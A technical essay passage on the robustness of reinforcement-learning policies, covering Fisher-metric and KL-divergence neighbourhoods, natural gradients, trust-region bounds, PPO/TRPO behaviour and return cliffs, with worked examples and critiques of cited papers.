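A is twice as fragile as B by the Euclidean measure, but B is 50 times as fragile as A by the KL measure. The KL ball lets each mean move by 0.14 of its own standard deviation, which is 0.014 for the precise joint and 1.41 for the noisy one, and B's return depends on the noisy one. Tuning the radii can't reconcile the two rankings, because changing r multiplies both Euclidean drops by the same factor, and changing ε does the same for the KL drops.

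At an optimum the gradient is zero and curvature takes over. If A = −∇²J is the curvature of the return there, the worst drops to second order are

$$\text{Euclidean: } \tfrac12 r^2\lambda_{\max}(A), \qquad \text{KL: } \varepsilon\,\lambda_{\max}(F^{-1}A)$$

With the same F and radii, a policy with curvature diag(4, 0) loses 0.02 in the Euclidean ball and 0.0004 in the KL ball. A policy with curvature diag(0, 1) loses 0.005 in the Euclidean ball and 1 in the KL ball, so the policies' ranking again reverses between the two balls. The average loss over random steps depends on the trace instead of the largest eigenvalue. For example, Gaussian noise with covariance τ²F⁻¹ lowers the return by about ½τ² tr(F⁻¹A) on average.

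Kim, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fisher SAM*, replace the Euclidean ball in sharpness-aware training (SAM) for classifiers with the ellipsoid. Their worst-case perturbation is the formula above with the sign flipped, because they look for the largest loss rather than the smallest return. To motivate the change, they compare two Gaussians with variance parameters of 10 and 20. A factor of 0.001 in the parameterisation makes the actual variances 1.01 and 1.02, so the KL divergence is only about 0.00002 nats although the parameters are 10 apart. Kim and colleagues also omit the factor of ½, so their constraint δᵀFδ ≤ γ² corresponds to a KL limit of γ²/2, which matters when comparing radii across papers.

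### The natural gradient, from Amari to reinforcement learning

This geometry entered machine learning as a way to train faster. In 1998, Shun-ichi Amari proposed that a learning algorithm should follow F⁻¹g, which he called the natural gradient, instead of the ordinary gradient g. The natural gradient gives the most improvement per unit of KL, whereas the ordinary gradient gives the most per unit of Euclidean distance. *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (2013) derives the natural gradient by fixing the KL change of each step and finding the direction of greatest improvement. A small step in the opposite direction is the most damaging one in a KL ball.

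Kakade (2001) brought the idea to reinforcement learning in *A Natural Policy Gradient*. He objected to ordinary gradient ascent partly because its units are inconsistent. If a parameter is in metres, the gradient of return with respect to it is in return per metre, so the two can't meaningfully be added. His alternative computes a Fisher matrix for each state and averages these matrices over the states the policy visits in the long run.

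In one of Kakade's tests, a controller had to hold a noisy one-dimensional system at zero. He multiplied the scale of one parameter or the other by 10 while keeping the same starting policy. The natural gradient reached a good score about a thousand times faster than the ordinary gradient, but its learning curves still differed a little between scalings. Kakade attributed this to the averaging over states, which he thought made F "not an invariant metric".

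That explanation looks wrong. Averaging over visited states makes F depend on the environment, but relabelling the policy's parameters does not change which states it visits. A likelier cause is that he added about 10⁻³ times the identity matrix to F at every step, to keep it from becoming singular as his policies became deterministic. The identity matrix corresponds to Euclidean distance, so adding it brings back the dependence on scale that F removes.

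Bagnell and Schneider (2003), in *Covariant Policy Search*, gave the state averaging a firmer basis by starting from the probability distribution over whole paths (sequences of states and actions). A path's probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient of the log-probability is a sum of ∇log π over the steps. Squaring and averaging this sum removes the cross terms, because each step's ∇log π averages to zero whatever came before. The Fisher matrix of the path distribution is therefore Kakade's average times the expected number of steps. Peters, Vijayakumar and Schaal (2003) likewise proved that Kakade's average gives the true natural gradient.

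The exact divergences add up in the same way, so if each step has a probability 1−γ of being the last, an expected KL of ε per step gives ε/(1−γ) over a path. The cart's road change produces 0.0037 nats per step, or 0.37 nats per path.

Kakade also pointed out that F contains no reward information, whereas the Hessian of the return contains the values of actions. Two tasks with the same dynamics, policy and visited states have the same F even if their rewards are opposite. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the KL ball which directions are harmful; that information comes only from g or A.

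### Does relabelling the parameters matter?

The exact KL ball cannot depend on how anyone labels the parameters, because its definition mentions only policies. The Fisher ellipsoid inherits this property for small steps. Let φ be a new set of parameters and M the matrix of derivatives ∂φ/∂θ, assumed invertible. A step δ becomes Mδ in the new parameters, and the Fisher matrix becomes M⁻ᵀFM⁻¹, so

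$$(M\delta)^\top (M^{-\top}FM^{-1})(M\delta) = \delta^\top F\delta$$

*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) gives this proof. The gradient of return becomes M⁻ᵀg, so gᵀF⁻¹g and the worst-case drop also stay the same.

The two-weight policy has a related property, since rescaling changes the weights but not the policy. With ε = 0.005, which allows the mean action to shift by 0.1, the ellipsoid's semi-axis in its sensitive direction is 0.07 at weights (1, 1) and 0.001 at (100, 0.01). The semi-axis shrinks just enough to keep the allowed shift in the mean action the same. The ellipsoid is unbounded in the other direction because F has a zero eigenvalue along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, where the policy stays the same.

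*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) points out that any way of measuring distance is invariant if the researcher writes it down explicitly and transforms it along with the parameters, which somewhat weakens invariance as an argument for F. A Euclidean ball transformed this way becomes an ellipsoid containing the same policies. Invariance is lost when someone changes the parameters and draws a new Euclidean ball instead of transforming the old one. On this view, F's main advantage is that nobody has to decide which parametrisation was the original. A theorem by Čencov gives a stronger reason to use the Fisher metric, showing that it is the only metric, up to scale, that respects a natural requirement on statistical summaries of the data. But the theorem concerns families of distributions, and for a policy the researcher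 still has to choose how to weight the states.

Invariance is also only approximate for steps of ordinary size. For the saturated policy with p = 0.999, using p itself as the parameter instead of z makes the Fisher information 1/(p(1−p)). With ε = 0.01, the ellipsoid in p reaches down to 0.9945, while the ellipsoid in z reaches down to p = 0.919. Neither matches the exact KL ball, which reaches down to 0.986. The ellipsoid in p also extends up to 1.003, which is not a valid probability.

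The natural gradient has the same weakness. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) describes the usual natural gradient update as a straight-line approximation to an invariant curve. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, bounds the resulting error by the curvature of the relabelling and the step size. The error is zero when the relabelling is linear, such as rescaling by fixed constants.

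### Testing a Fisher-based sharpness measure

In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) use this invariance to answer Dinh and colleagues' objection to flatness. They define "Riemannian sharpness" as tr(F⁻¹H), where H is the Hessian of a classifier's loss at a minimum. This is the average-case formula from earlier, with loss in place of return. A change of parameters multiplies F and H by the same factors of M, which cancel in the trace.

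Their proof assumes that F has an inverse. For networks with the rescaling symmetry, including those that Dinh and colleagues used, it does not, because F has a zero eigenvalue for every direction that leaves the output unchanged. One can instead use the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros alone, because H is also zero along a symmetry at a minimum of the loss. Suppose the return of the two-weight policy is at a maximum and has curvature c with respect to the mean action. The trace of the ordinary Hessian then has magnitude 2c at (1, 1) and about 10,000c at (100, 0.01), while the Fisher version has magnitude cσ² at both.

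The measure can also become uninformative. Martens explains that H equals F when a classifier's predicted probabilities match the data perfectly. The trace of F⁻¹H is then the number of parameters, however flat or sharp the minimum is. Policies don't have this problem because F is not tied to the Hessian of the return in this way.

Ahmed and colleagues estimated only the diagonal of F and added a small constant to each entry (damping). They acknowledge that this estimator is not exactly invariant. It drifted when they rescaled layers, though much less than the Hessian trace did. They attribute the drift to re-estimating F at the new weights. But if a weight grows by a factor of k, its diagonal entries in F and H both shrink by a factor of k², so their ratio is unchanged. For this kind of rescaling, the drift must come from damping or sampling noise. With a damping constant of 0.01, the diagonal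 measure for the two-weight policy with σ = 1 falls from 1.98c at (1, 1) to 1.01c at (100, 0.01).

They also overstate K-FAC's invariance by suggesting that exact invariance under arbitrary relabelling needs a structured estimator such as K-FAC, which approximates F layer by layer with products of smaller matrices. *A Coordinate-Free Construction of Scalable Natural Gradient* (2018) proves that K-FAC is invariant to affine changes (linear maps plus shifts) of the signals between layers, and gives a simple example of a relabelling outside that class, permuting the entries of a weight matrix.

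The results give little reason to prefer the Fisher measure in practice. On handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), it was about 500 times the Hessian trace in every run where Ahmed and colleagues report both, so the two carried the same information. They attribute such proportionality to F being nearly the same in all directions, but damping that swamped F would produce the same result. On CIFAR-10, the measures disagreed in the final results for two training algorithms with the same batch size. The network trained with Adam was flatter than the one trained with plain stochastic gradient descent by the Fisher measure (226,738 against 386,247), but sharper by the Hessian trace (1,158 against 826). The network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent was slightly more accurate (80.3% against 79.4%), which weakly favours the Hessian trace, the Euclidean measure. Ahmed and colleagues'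 theoretical bound on test error doesn't support the Fisher measure either. As printed, the bound gets smaller as Riemannian sharpness increases, which is the reverse of the conclusion they draw from it.

Other invariant measures have narrower guarantees. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses the Fisher–Rao norm, θᵀFθ, which is proportional to the KL divergence that results from enlarging all the weights by the same small percentage. The paper describes the norm as invariant to layer rescaling in architectures that satisfy the assumptions behind it.

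### Estimating F for a real network

A network with a million parameters has a Fisher matrix F with 10¹² entries, about 4 terabytes in single precision, but there is no need to store it. Martens describes how to multiply F by a vector using one linearised forward pass and one backward pass, and an iterative solver can then find the v for which Fv = g. The worst-case drop is √(2ε gᵀv). F exists only for policies that output probabilities, so a deterministic controller has no Fisher matrix until someone adds noise to its actions, and the noise level then sets the scale of the result.

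A singular F causes more trouble. Thomas points out in *GeNGA* that the standard theory of the natural gradient assumes a positive definite matrix, but F is only guaranteed to have no negative eigenvalues. The cart's F, for example, has two zero eigenvalues, one for each null direction. *Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient with Hessian-aided Momentum Variance Reduction* (2024) uses the pseudo-inverse, which is safe when F and g are exact. This is because ∇log π has no component along a direction with zero Fisher information in any state the policy visits, so the gradient of return has none either.

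This argument can fail with sampled data. The estimated F has rank at most the number of sampled states times the number of independent action parameters. For a robot with six joints and 1,000 recorded states, the rank is at most 6,000. If the network has a million parameters, the estimated ellipsoid is unbounded in at least 994,000 directions, most of which may matter in states that the sample missed. If g comes from different data, it can point partly along these directions, and the worst-case formula then fails. Martens recommends computing F and g from the same data. Damping also bounds the ellipsoid, but it weakens invariance, as it probably did in Kakade's experiment.

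Estimating F from actions that weren't drawn from the policy introduces a different error. F averages over the policy's own actions, whereas the "empirical Fisher" common in supervised learning uses the dataset's labels. Martens gives an example with a Gaussian whose mean is θ and a single data point at zero. The true F is 1 everywhere, but the empirical version is θ², so at θ = 0.1 the KL ball appears ten times too wide. In reinforcement learning, actions recorded while running the policy itself avoid this error, but actions from an older policy or a human demonstrator do not.

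Diagonal approximations discard the pairwise information that made F useful. If we rotate the two-joint robot's parameters by 45 degrees, each new parameter moves both joints, and the diagonal entries of F are both about 50. Without the off-diagonal entries, behaviour appears about equally sensitive to changes in every direction in parameter space. The estimated worst drop falls from 0.71 to 0.01 for policy B and rises from 0.014 to 0.02 for policy A, so A again ranks as the more fragile, as it did in the Euclidean ball.

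Kim and colleagues' implementation of Fisher SAM estimates each diagonal entry as the square of that parameter's own batch gradient. Without damping, gᵀF⁻¹g would then equal the number of parameters for every network, whatever its sharpness. Their damping constant prevents this, but the shape of the neighbourhood then depends heavily on that constant. This may be why the method's advantage did not show up in a later comparison. Dufort-Labbé, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization*, trained four image classifiers on each of two datasets with Fisher SAM and ordinary SAM. Fisher SAM was ahead in one of the eight comparisons, tied in one and behind in six, with no gap larger than 0.3 percentage points. Their own method, which learns a slowly changing metric, beat both, but it uses that metric for the training update as well as the neighbourhood,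 so the gain may not come from the neighbourhood.

For large radii, we can check a step computed from F by running the old and new networks on the recorded states and computing the KL divergence directly. For the saturated policy above, the divergence would be 0.079 nats instead of the intended 0.01, and shortening the step from 4.47 to 2.62 would bring it back to the limit. The check needs only forward passes, and it works equally well for steps chosen without F, including random ones from a Euclidean ball.

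## What does a small KL divergence guarantee about return?

When episodes are long, a small KL divergence guarantees very little about return. A proven lower bound applies to the return of every policy in an expected-KL ball, but at common settings (a discount of 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.01) it usually allows losses larger than the whole return. This is only partly because the proof is loose. A KL ball of that size around the cart's policy contains a policy that loses more than half of the return.

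### Return as a sum of advantages

The advantage A^π(s,a) is the change in expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards, instead of following π from the start. If V^π(s) is the expected return from state s, r the reward and s′ the next state, then

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V^{\pi}(s') - V^{\pi}(s)\right]$$

For the cart with a score gap of 7, V is 91.6 on the road. Swerving there has an advantage of −91.6, because it yields a return of zero, and going straight has an advantage of 0.08. The advantage averaged over the policy's own actions is zero in every state.

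In 2002 Kakade and Langford expressed the return of any other policy π′ in terms of these advantages. Their result is now known as the performance-difference lemma:

$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'}}\left[\bar A(s)\right]}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \bar A(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

Here Ā(s) is the expected advantage of π′ in state s.

Schulman and colleagues prove this by summing the discounted advantages along a path generated by π′. Each advantage equals r + γV(s′) − V(s) on average, so the V terms of neighbouring steps cancel in the discounted sum. This leaves the path's total discounted reward minus V at the starting state, which averages to J(π′) − J(π) over paths.

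The lemma is exact however different the two policies are, but its states come from π′, so using it requires running π′. The approximation described earlier, usually called the surrogate, takes the states from π instead. When the cart's score on the road changes from 7 to 5, the changed policy's expected advantage there is −0.53. Weighting this by the changed cart's share of time on the road, 0.60, gives the true change in return, −31.9. The surrogate uses the original cart's share, 0.917, and gives −48.6. Its estimate is too low here because the changed cart spends less time on the road, the only place it can still lose anything. The estimate is too high when the changed policy spends more time in states where it does badly.

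### The trust-region bound

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, bounded the surrogate's error using only the average divergence between the policies. Let Ā_max be the largest expected advantage, in absolute value, that π′ has in any state. The argument has three steps:

1. Swapping one state distribution for the other changes the result by at most Ā_max/(1−γ) times the summed absolute difference between the distributions.
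2. That difference is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the expected total variation between the policies. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears because one changed action can put the agent on a different course for the rest of the episode.
3. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), converts total variation into KL. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so an expected KL of ε implies an expected total variation of at most √(ε/2).

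Together these give

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[\bar A(s)\right]}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar A_{\max}$$

Achiam and colleagues put the changed policy first in the KL divergence, while *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proves the same bound with the original policy first. Both orders are correct because total variation is symmetric and Pinsker's inequality holds in either direction.

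With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the last term (the penalty) is about 1,400 times Ā_max. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous unless Ā_max is below about 0.07. This means that the changed policy's choice of action must not lower the return by more than about 0.07 on average in any state. If Ā_max is 1, a penalty of 10 requires an ε of about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Trust-region methods choose π′ to maximise the surrogate, which is then at least zero, so the penalty alone limits how much return they can lose. A robustness estimate must also cover policies in the ball whose surrogate is negative, and a negative surrogate can add up to 100 times Ā_max to the possible loss.

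Most of the looseness can be traced on the cart's road change, whose expected KL is 0.0037:

| Error in the surrogate's prediction | Points of return |
|---|---|
| True error | 16.7 |
| Bound after step 1 | 33.5 |
| Bound after step 2 | 55.7 |
| Bound after step 3 | 449 |

Converting total variation to KL loosens the bound by far the most, because Pinsker's inequality is loose for near-deterministic policies. On the road, the true total variation is 0.0058, while the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.045. Someone who can compute both policies' action probabilities on recorded states should therefore measure total variation directly. This takes no more work than measuring KL and gives a bound about eight times tighter here, though even that bound does not rule out losing the entire return.

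The bound's numerical value is seldom useful, but its form shows what robustness depends on. The penalty grows with the square of the horizon 1/(1−γ), so a horizon ten times longer requires an ε 10,000 times smaller to keep the penalty the same. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is only 13, and the maximum return is 10. In a one-step problem (γ = 0) the penalty disappears, because changing the policy cannot change which states the agent visits.

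The loss in return can scale with the square of the horizon, so this factor isn't an artefact of the proof either. A cart that never swerves has a return of 100. Raising its swerve probability to 0.001 lowers the return to 90.9, a loss of about 9,000 per unit of probability, which is close to 1/(1−γ)² = 10,000.

When Ā_max is small, no choice of action matters much, and a policy can be robust however far its behaviour moves, as the cart's ditch change showed. Achiam and colleagues also apply the bound to safety, using it for costs that an agent must keep below a limit. Their worst-case overshoot has the same multiplier of 1,400, applied to the largest expected advantage in cost. They acknowledge that the guaranteed version of their method would take steps too small to be practical, and they use a KL limit instead.

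### The worst policy in a KL ball

Lower bounds hold for every environment, so they can be far too cautious about a particular one. In a one-step problem the worst policy can be found exactly. Let r(a) be the return that follows action a, and minimise the average return over all policies with KL(π′‖π) ≤ ε. This is reverse KL, with the changed policy first. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

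$$\pi'(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,e^{-\beta r(a)}}{\sum_{b}\pi(b)\,e^{-\beta r(b)}}$$

where β is as large as the KL limit allows. The worst policy is the original one, reweighted exponentially towards bad outcomes. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, list the same form with a positive exponent as the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. (They call this order of the policies "forward", the opposite of the usage here.)

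For small β, the average return falls by about β·Var, where Var is the variance of r(a) under the original policy, and the KL divergence is about ½β²Var. Eliminating β gives

$$\text{worst drop} \approx \sqrt{2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}}$$

A KL limit of 0.01 thus allows the average return to fall by about 0.14 standard deviations. Forward KL gives the same drop for small ε.

In a long task, an adversary can spend more of the KL budget in states where actions matter more. The best allocation gives a first-order drop of

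$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\right]}$$

This worst drop equals the Fisher formula √(2ε gᵀF⁻¹g) when the policy has a score that can be adjusted independently for every state and action. The worst drop may be smaller for a network that can produce only some policies.

For the cart at ε = 0.01, the first-order formula predicts a drop of 37.5. The exact worst policy in the forward-KL ball swerves with probability 0.0142 and has a return of 40.9, a drop of 50.7, or 55% of the original return. For that policy, the trust-region bound permits a drop of about 1,800. In this example, the formula is much closer than the bound to the actual drop, but it underestimates the drop and so makes the original policy seem more robust than it is.

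### How a rare harmful action becomes common

Suppose a policy has two actions, one harmless and one harmful, and takes the harmful one with probability 0.01 at each step. Under a reverse KL limit of 0.01 nats per step, that probability can rise to 0.027. The small-ε formula gives 0.024.

Over 100 steps, an increase of 1.7 percentage points in the harmful action's probability raises the chance of at least one harmful action from 63% to about 94%. Under forward KL, the harmful action's probability can reach 0.031, which raises that chance to about 96%.

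The jump is possible because divergence accumulates under a per-step limit. A divergence of 0.01 nats at each of 100 steps adds up to 1 nat over the whole path. If the limit of 0.01 nats applied to the whole path and the policy spread it evenly, the harmful action's probability could rise only to 0.0114 at each step, and the chance of at least one harmful action would be 68%. A KL figure is therefore of little use unless we know whether it is per action or per episode.

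Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, apply a one-step version of this theory to language models. They treat a whole response as a single action with a score between 0 and 1, and argue that the KL divergence from the base model limits how much the average score can change. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.01 nats per response gives a useful limit of 0.07. If the divergence is instead 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token response accumulates 1 nat and the limit rises to 0.71, which is most of the score's range.

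### Which policy goes first

The order of the policies in the KL divergence matters most for actions that the original policy never takes. Reverse KL is infinite if the changed policy gives such an action any probability, so a reverse-KL ball of any finite size excludes that policy. Forward KL averages only over the original policy's actions, so a new action affects it only by taking probability from the others. If the new action has probability q, the forward divergence is −log(1−q), and a limit of 0.01 allows q to reach 0.00995.

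For a cart that never swerves, a forward limit of 0.01 therefore permits a swerve on almost 1% of steps, which cuts the return from 100 to 49.9. A reverse limit permits no swerving, so the return stays at 100. The gap is smaller for the original softmax cart, which already swerves occasionally. Its worst return is 40.9 in the forward ball and 54.5 in the reverse ball.

A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so a reverse KL limit never completely rules out an action. The protection weakens quickly as the action's original probability rises from zero. Under a reverse limit of 0.01, an action with a probability of one in a million can reach about 1 in 640. Over 100 steps, that gives a 15% chance of taking the action at least once, which the original policy would almost never do.

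Reverse KL has the opposite weakness, because it can stay small even when a policy drops a rare action entirely. If a driving policy brakes hard on 0.9% of steps, a changed policy that never brakes hard is only 0.009 nats away in reverse KL, but infinitely far in forward KL. Forward KL is therefore better for guarding against the loss of a rare but essential action, and reverse KL for guarding against the gain of a harmful one. Someone worried about both can require both divergences to be small.

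The order makes almost no difference to a small training step, but it matters for a worst-case search over rare actions.

### Mean KL or maximum KL

Schulman and colleagues' trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) made KL limits standard in reinforcement learning. Its theory originally limited the largest divergence in any state. The penalty was 4γA_max α²/(1−γ)², where α is the largest total variation between the two policies in any state and A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action. The square comes from a coupling argument, in which both policies run with the same random numbers so that they choose different actions with probability at most α at each step. The surrogate already accounts for the first disagreement, so an error requires at least two, and the probability of that scales with α².

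This version of the bound is no more usable. Schulman and colleagues use a weaker form of Pinsker's inequality to replace the squared total variation with the KL divergence, so a maximum KL of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 400 times A_max. For the cart, A_max is 91.6.

Schulman and colleagues departed from the theory in two ways to make a practical algorithm. The theoretical penalty led to tiny steps, so they replaced it with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, set to 0.01 in their experiments. They also replaced the maximum KL with the mean, which is more tractable. Their evidence that the mean works as well comes from a single easy task, balancing a pole on a cart with a six-parameter policy. They could run the maximum-KL version only on this task, where it learned somewhat more slowly than the mean-KL version.

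Achiam and colleagues later justified using the mean with a bound that uses the average divergence directly. But Ā_max, which also appears in the bound, is still a maximum over all states. A small maximum KL forces Ā_max to be small because the policy cannot change much in any state. With a small mean KL, Ā_max can still be large, since the policy can change a lot in a rarely visited state without raising the mean much. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) still states the improvement guarantee in terms of the maximum KL.

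Otto and colleagues (2021) returned to limiting the divergence in each state, and built the limit into the network. A final layer moves each state's Gaussian action distribution back towards the old one until it is within the limit. If σ is fixed, the divergence is proportional to the squared shift in the mean, so a state at 0.04 nats with a limit of 0.01 needs its shift halved. This prevents large changes in a few states from being averaged away, but the loss in return can still build up over many steps.

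### How well the theory describes training

The theory also assumes exact advantages, which real algorithms have to estimate. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested several such assumptions on simulated robots trained with TRPO and PPO. Early in training, the surrogate and the true return rose and fell together around the current policy. Later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true return.

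Sampling error accounts for part of the mismatch. The algorithms estimated each update from about 2,000 state–action pairs, and these gradients correlated poorly with gradients computed from millions of pairs. On the walking task, the learned value function was off by about 50%. When Ilyas and colleagues used far more data, TRPO's surrogate matched the true return much better, but PPO's did not.

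PPO tries to limit each update without computing a KL divergence. For each action taken, it computes the ratio ρ = π′(a|s)/π(a|s) and removes any incentive to push ρ outside a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao Geometry* (Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch, 2025) explains how this ratio relates to total variation, which is half the average of |ρ − 1| over the original policy's actions. If every ratio stayed in that range, the total variation would be at most 0.1.

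In practice the ratios do not stay in the range. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured the largest ratio and the mean KL between successive policies on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot. TRPO and two versions of PPO all kept the mean KL small, but their largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the limit of 1.2. The results were nearly the same on states and actions that had not been used for the update, which supports estimating mean KL from recorded states.

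PPO's clipping does not enforce its limit. Every ratio starts at 1, so the first step of an update is the same as it would be without clipping. If that step moves a ratio out of the range in the direction the objective rewards, clipping sets that action's gradient to zero but does not bring the ratio back. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that PPO stays within its limit when it makes only one pass over each batch, whereas Engstrom and colleagues used ten.

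Enforcing the limit may matter less for return than the theory suggests. Engstrom and colleagues compared average returns with and without clipping, and with and without a set of implementation details such as reward scaling and a decaying learning rate:

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with details | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO with details, no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
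| PPO without details | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with details | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without details | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

PPO with the details but without clipping beat clipped PPO without the details on all three tasks. However, the learning rate found by hyperparameter search was 5 to 7.5 times lower without clipping, so smaller parameter steps may have limited policy changes instead. The result therefore doesn't show that large policy changes are harmless.

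The same search chose KL limits of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.13 for plain TRPO on the three tasks. At those limits the bound's multiplier is between 2,800 and 5,000, so the best-performing trust regions are far outside the range where the theory guarantees anything. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* also finds no strong correspondence between enforcing a trust region and improving the policy. It adds that in many continuous control problems the return may have no gradient, in which case the surrogate doesn't match the return even to first order.

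### A squared penalty averaged over states

PPO's clipped objective is not a lower bound on the change in return, so raising it need not raise the return. Lascu and colleagues try to give a PPO-like method such a bound. Earlier bounds penalised either the squared total variation in the worst state, as in TRPO, or the unsquared total variation averaged over states, as in Achiam and colleagues' result. Lascu and colleagues derive a bound that uses the squared total variation averaged over the states that the old policy visits. Squaring makes the penalty much smaller for small policy changes, because halving the total variation cuts the penalty to a quarter.

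Their algorithm, Fisher–Rao PPO, replaces clipping with a smooth penalty on the ratio, derived from a distance between probability distributions closely related to Fisher information. Total variation has a kink where the two policies agree, which had blocked the standard convergence proofs. With the smooth penalty, they prove that no update makes the policy worse. When the policy can be set freely in every state, they also prove that the gap between its return and the best possible return shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n updates, whatever the number of states or actions.

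An averaged, squared penalty cannot bound the loss in every environment if its constant depends only on the rewards and the discount. Suppose the road used by the cart that never swerves has an exit onto a side street, where the old policy would drive equally well but never goes. A changed policy takes the exit with probability t at each step and then drives straight into a ditch. The surrogate loss is zero, because the old policy never visits the side street. Reducing t from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the true loss from 9.0 to 1.0 but lowers the averaged squared total variation a hundredfold, so for small enough t the penalty is smaller than the loss. A guarantee of this kind needs a further condition, such as a limit on how much more often the new policy can visit any state than the old one did.

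## How does return vary around trained control policies?

Trust-region bounds have to hold in every environment, so they don't show how much return is lost near a particular trained policy. Researchers have measured this in simulated robots and games by running many copies of a trained policy, each with slightly changed parameters, and recording their returns. They found that random changes are often harmless, but that some very short steps, including ordinary training updates, can cut the return by half or more. Almost all of them measured step size in parameter space, so a sudden drop in return could mean either that the policy's behaviour changed a lot or that a small change in behaviour had a large effect in that environment.

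### Cliffs along the gradient

Early plots of return around trained policies looked fairly reassuring. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018) found that return varies more smoothly when a policy's actions are more random (higher entropy). *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found almost spherical peaks around policies trained on simulated movement tasks. The peaks were much less regular when the optimiser chose a fixed list of joint torques instead of a policy, and they grew noisier as the movements got longer. This makes sense because a policy, unlike a fixed list of torques, can react to the current state and correct earlier errors.

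In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted return around PPO policies in 27 environments, from pole balancing to Atari games. They first moved the policy's parameters in random directions, scaling each unit's part of the step to the size of that unit's weights. In the easiest tasks, the region of high return often filled the whole plot. In games with rare rewards, the surface was flat in some places and spiky in others.

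They then moved along the policy gradient, which they estimated from a million environment steps and scaled to length 1. In almost every environment, some checkpoints had a cliff, where return held steady or rose briefly and then dropped sharply. A checkpoint counted as having a cliff if its return fell by at least half within a distance of 0.04 and the fall was at least a quarter of the full range of returns measured in that task. The most extreme cliffs were in easy tasks such as CartPole. Moving along the gradient can be relied on to increase return only for steps short enough for the first-order approximation to hold.

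Sullivan and colleagues acknowledged that scaling random and gradient directions differently might create false cliffs. A random step of size 1 is as long as the network's whole weight vector, whereas a gradient step of size 1 has length 1. A trained network's weight vector is usually much longer than 1, so on axes with the same range, the mismatch should make the gradient direction look gentler than it is.

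To find out whether cliffs affect training, they took 12 cliff checkpoints and 12 others and trained briefly from each, using PPO and an older method, A2C (advantage actor-critic), which does not clip its updates. They tried eight combinations of learning rate and batch size:

| Average change in return | Cliff checkpoints | Other checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | −8.5% to −0.3% | −0.3% to +4.4% |
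| PPO | −0.2% to +0.1% | −0.4% to +0.4% |

A2C lost return on the cliffs in all eight combinations and gained return elsewhere in seven, so the cliffs are not just an artefact of plotting. Sullivan and colleagues took the results as evidence that PPO handles cliffs better than A2C. But PPO gained almost nothing on ordinary checkpoints either, even at a learning rate of 0.5, which would normally wreck a network, so it may just have changed its policies very little. The KL divergence of each update would have shown whether it did, but they did not report it.

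### The policies that training would reach next

Neither a random direction nor an exact gradient matches what a training algorithm does, which is to take a noisy step based on a limited batch of data. Rahn and colleagues therefore studied the returns that follow one such step. If u is the algorithm's update rule and X is a random batch, the post-update return is

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = J(\pi_{u(\theta, X)})$$

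The post-update return distribution is the distribution of a policy's return after an update, taken over batches. It describes a third kind of neighbourhood, consisting of the policies that training could reach next, each weighted by its probability.

The radius of this neighbourhood depends on the learning rate. Rahn and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0026 for PPO and 0.0003 for TD3 and SAC. Their optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, so a PPO step could be nearly nine times as long as a TD3 or SAC step. Longer steps can therefore make a policy look more fragile under one algorithm than another, even if the surrounding returns are the same.

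They sampled 1,000 updates from each of 600 policies, 200 per algorithm, on simulated robots. Policies with similar average returns had very different left-tail probabilities (the share of updates that cut return to less than half its most common value). This share was close to zero for some policies and around 10% for others. Two SAC policies for Hopper, a one-legged robot, show how gait can explain such a difference. One hopped upright and very steadily, while the other leaned into a curved gait that was sometimes faster but often failed after an update.

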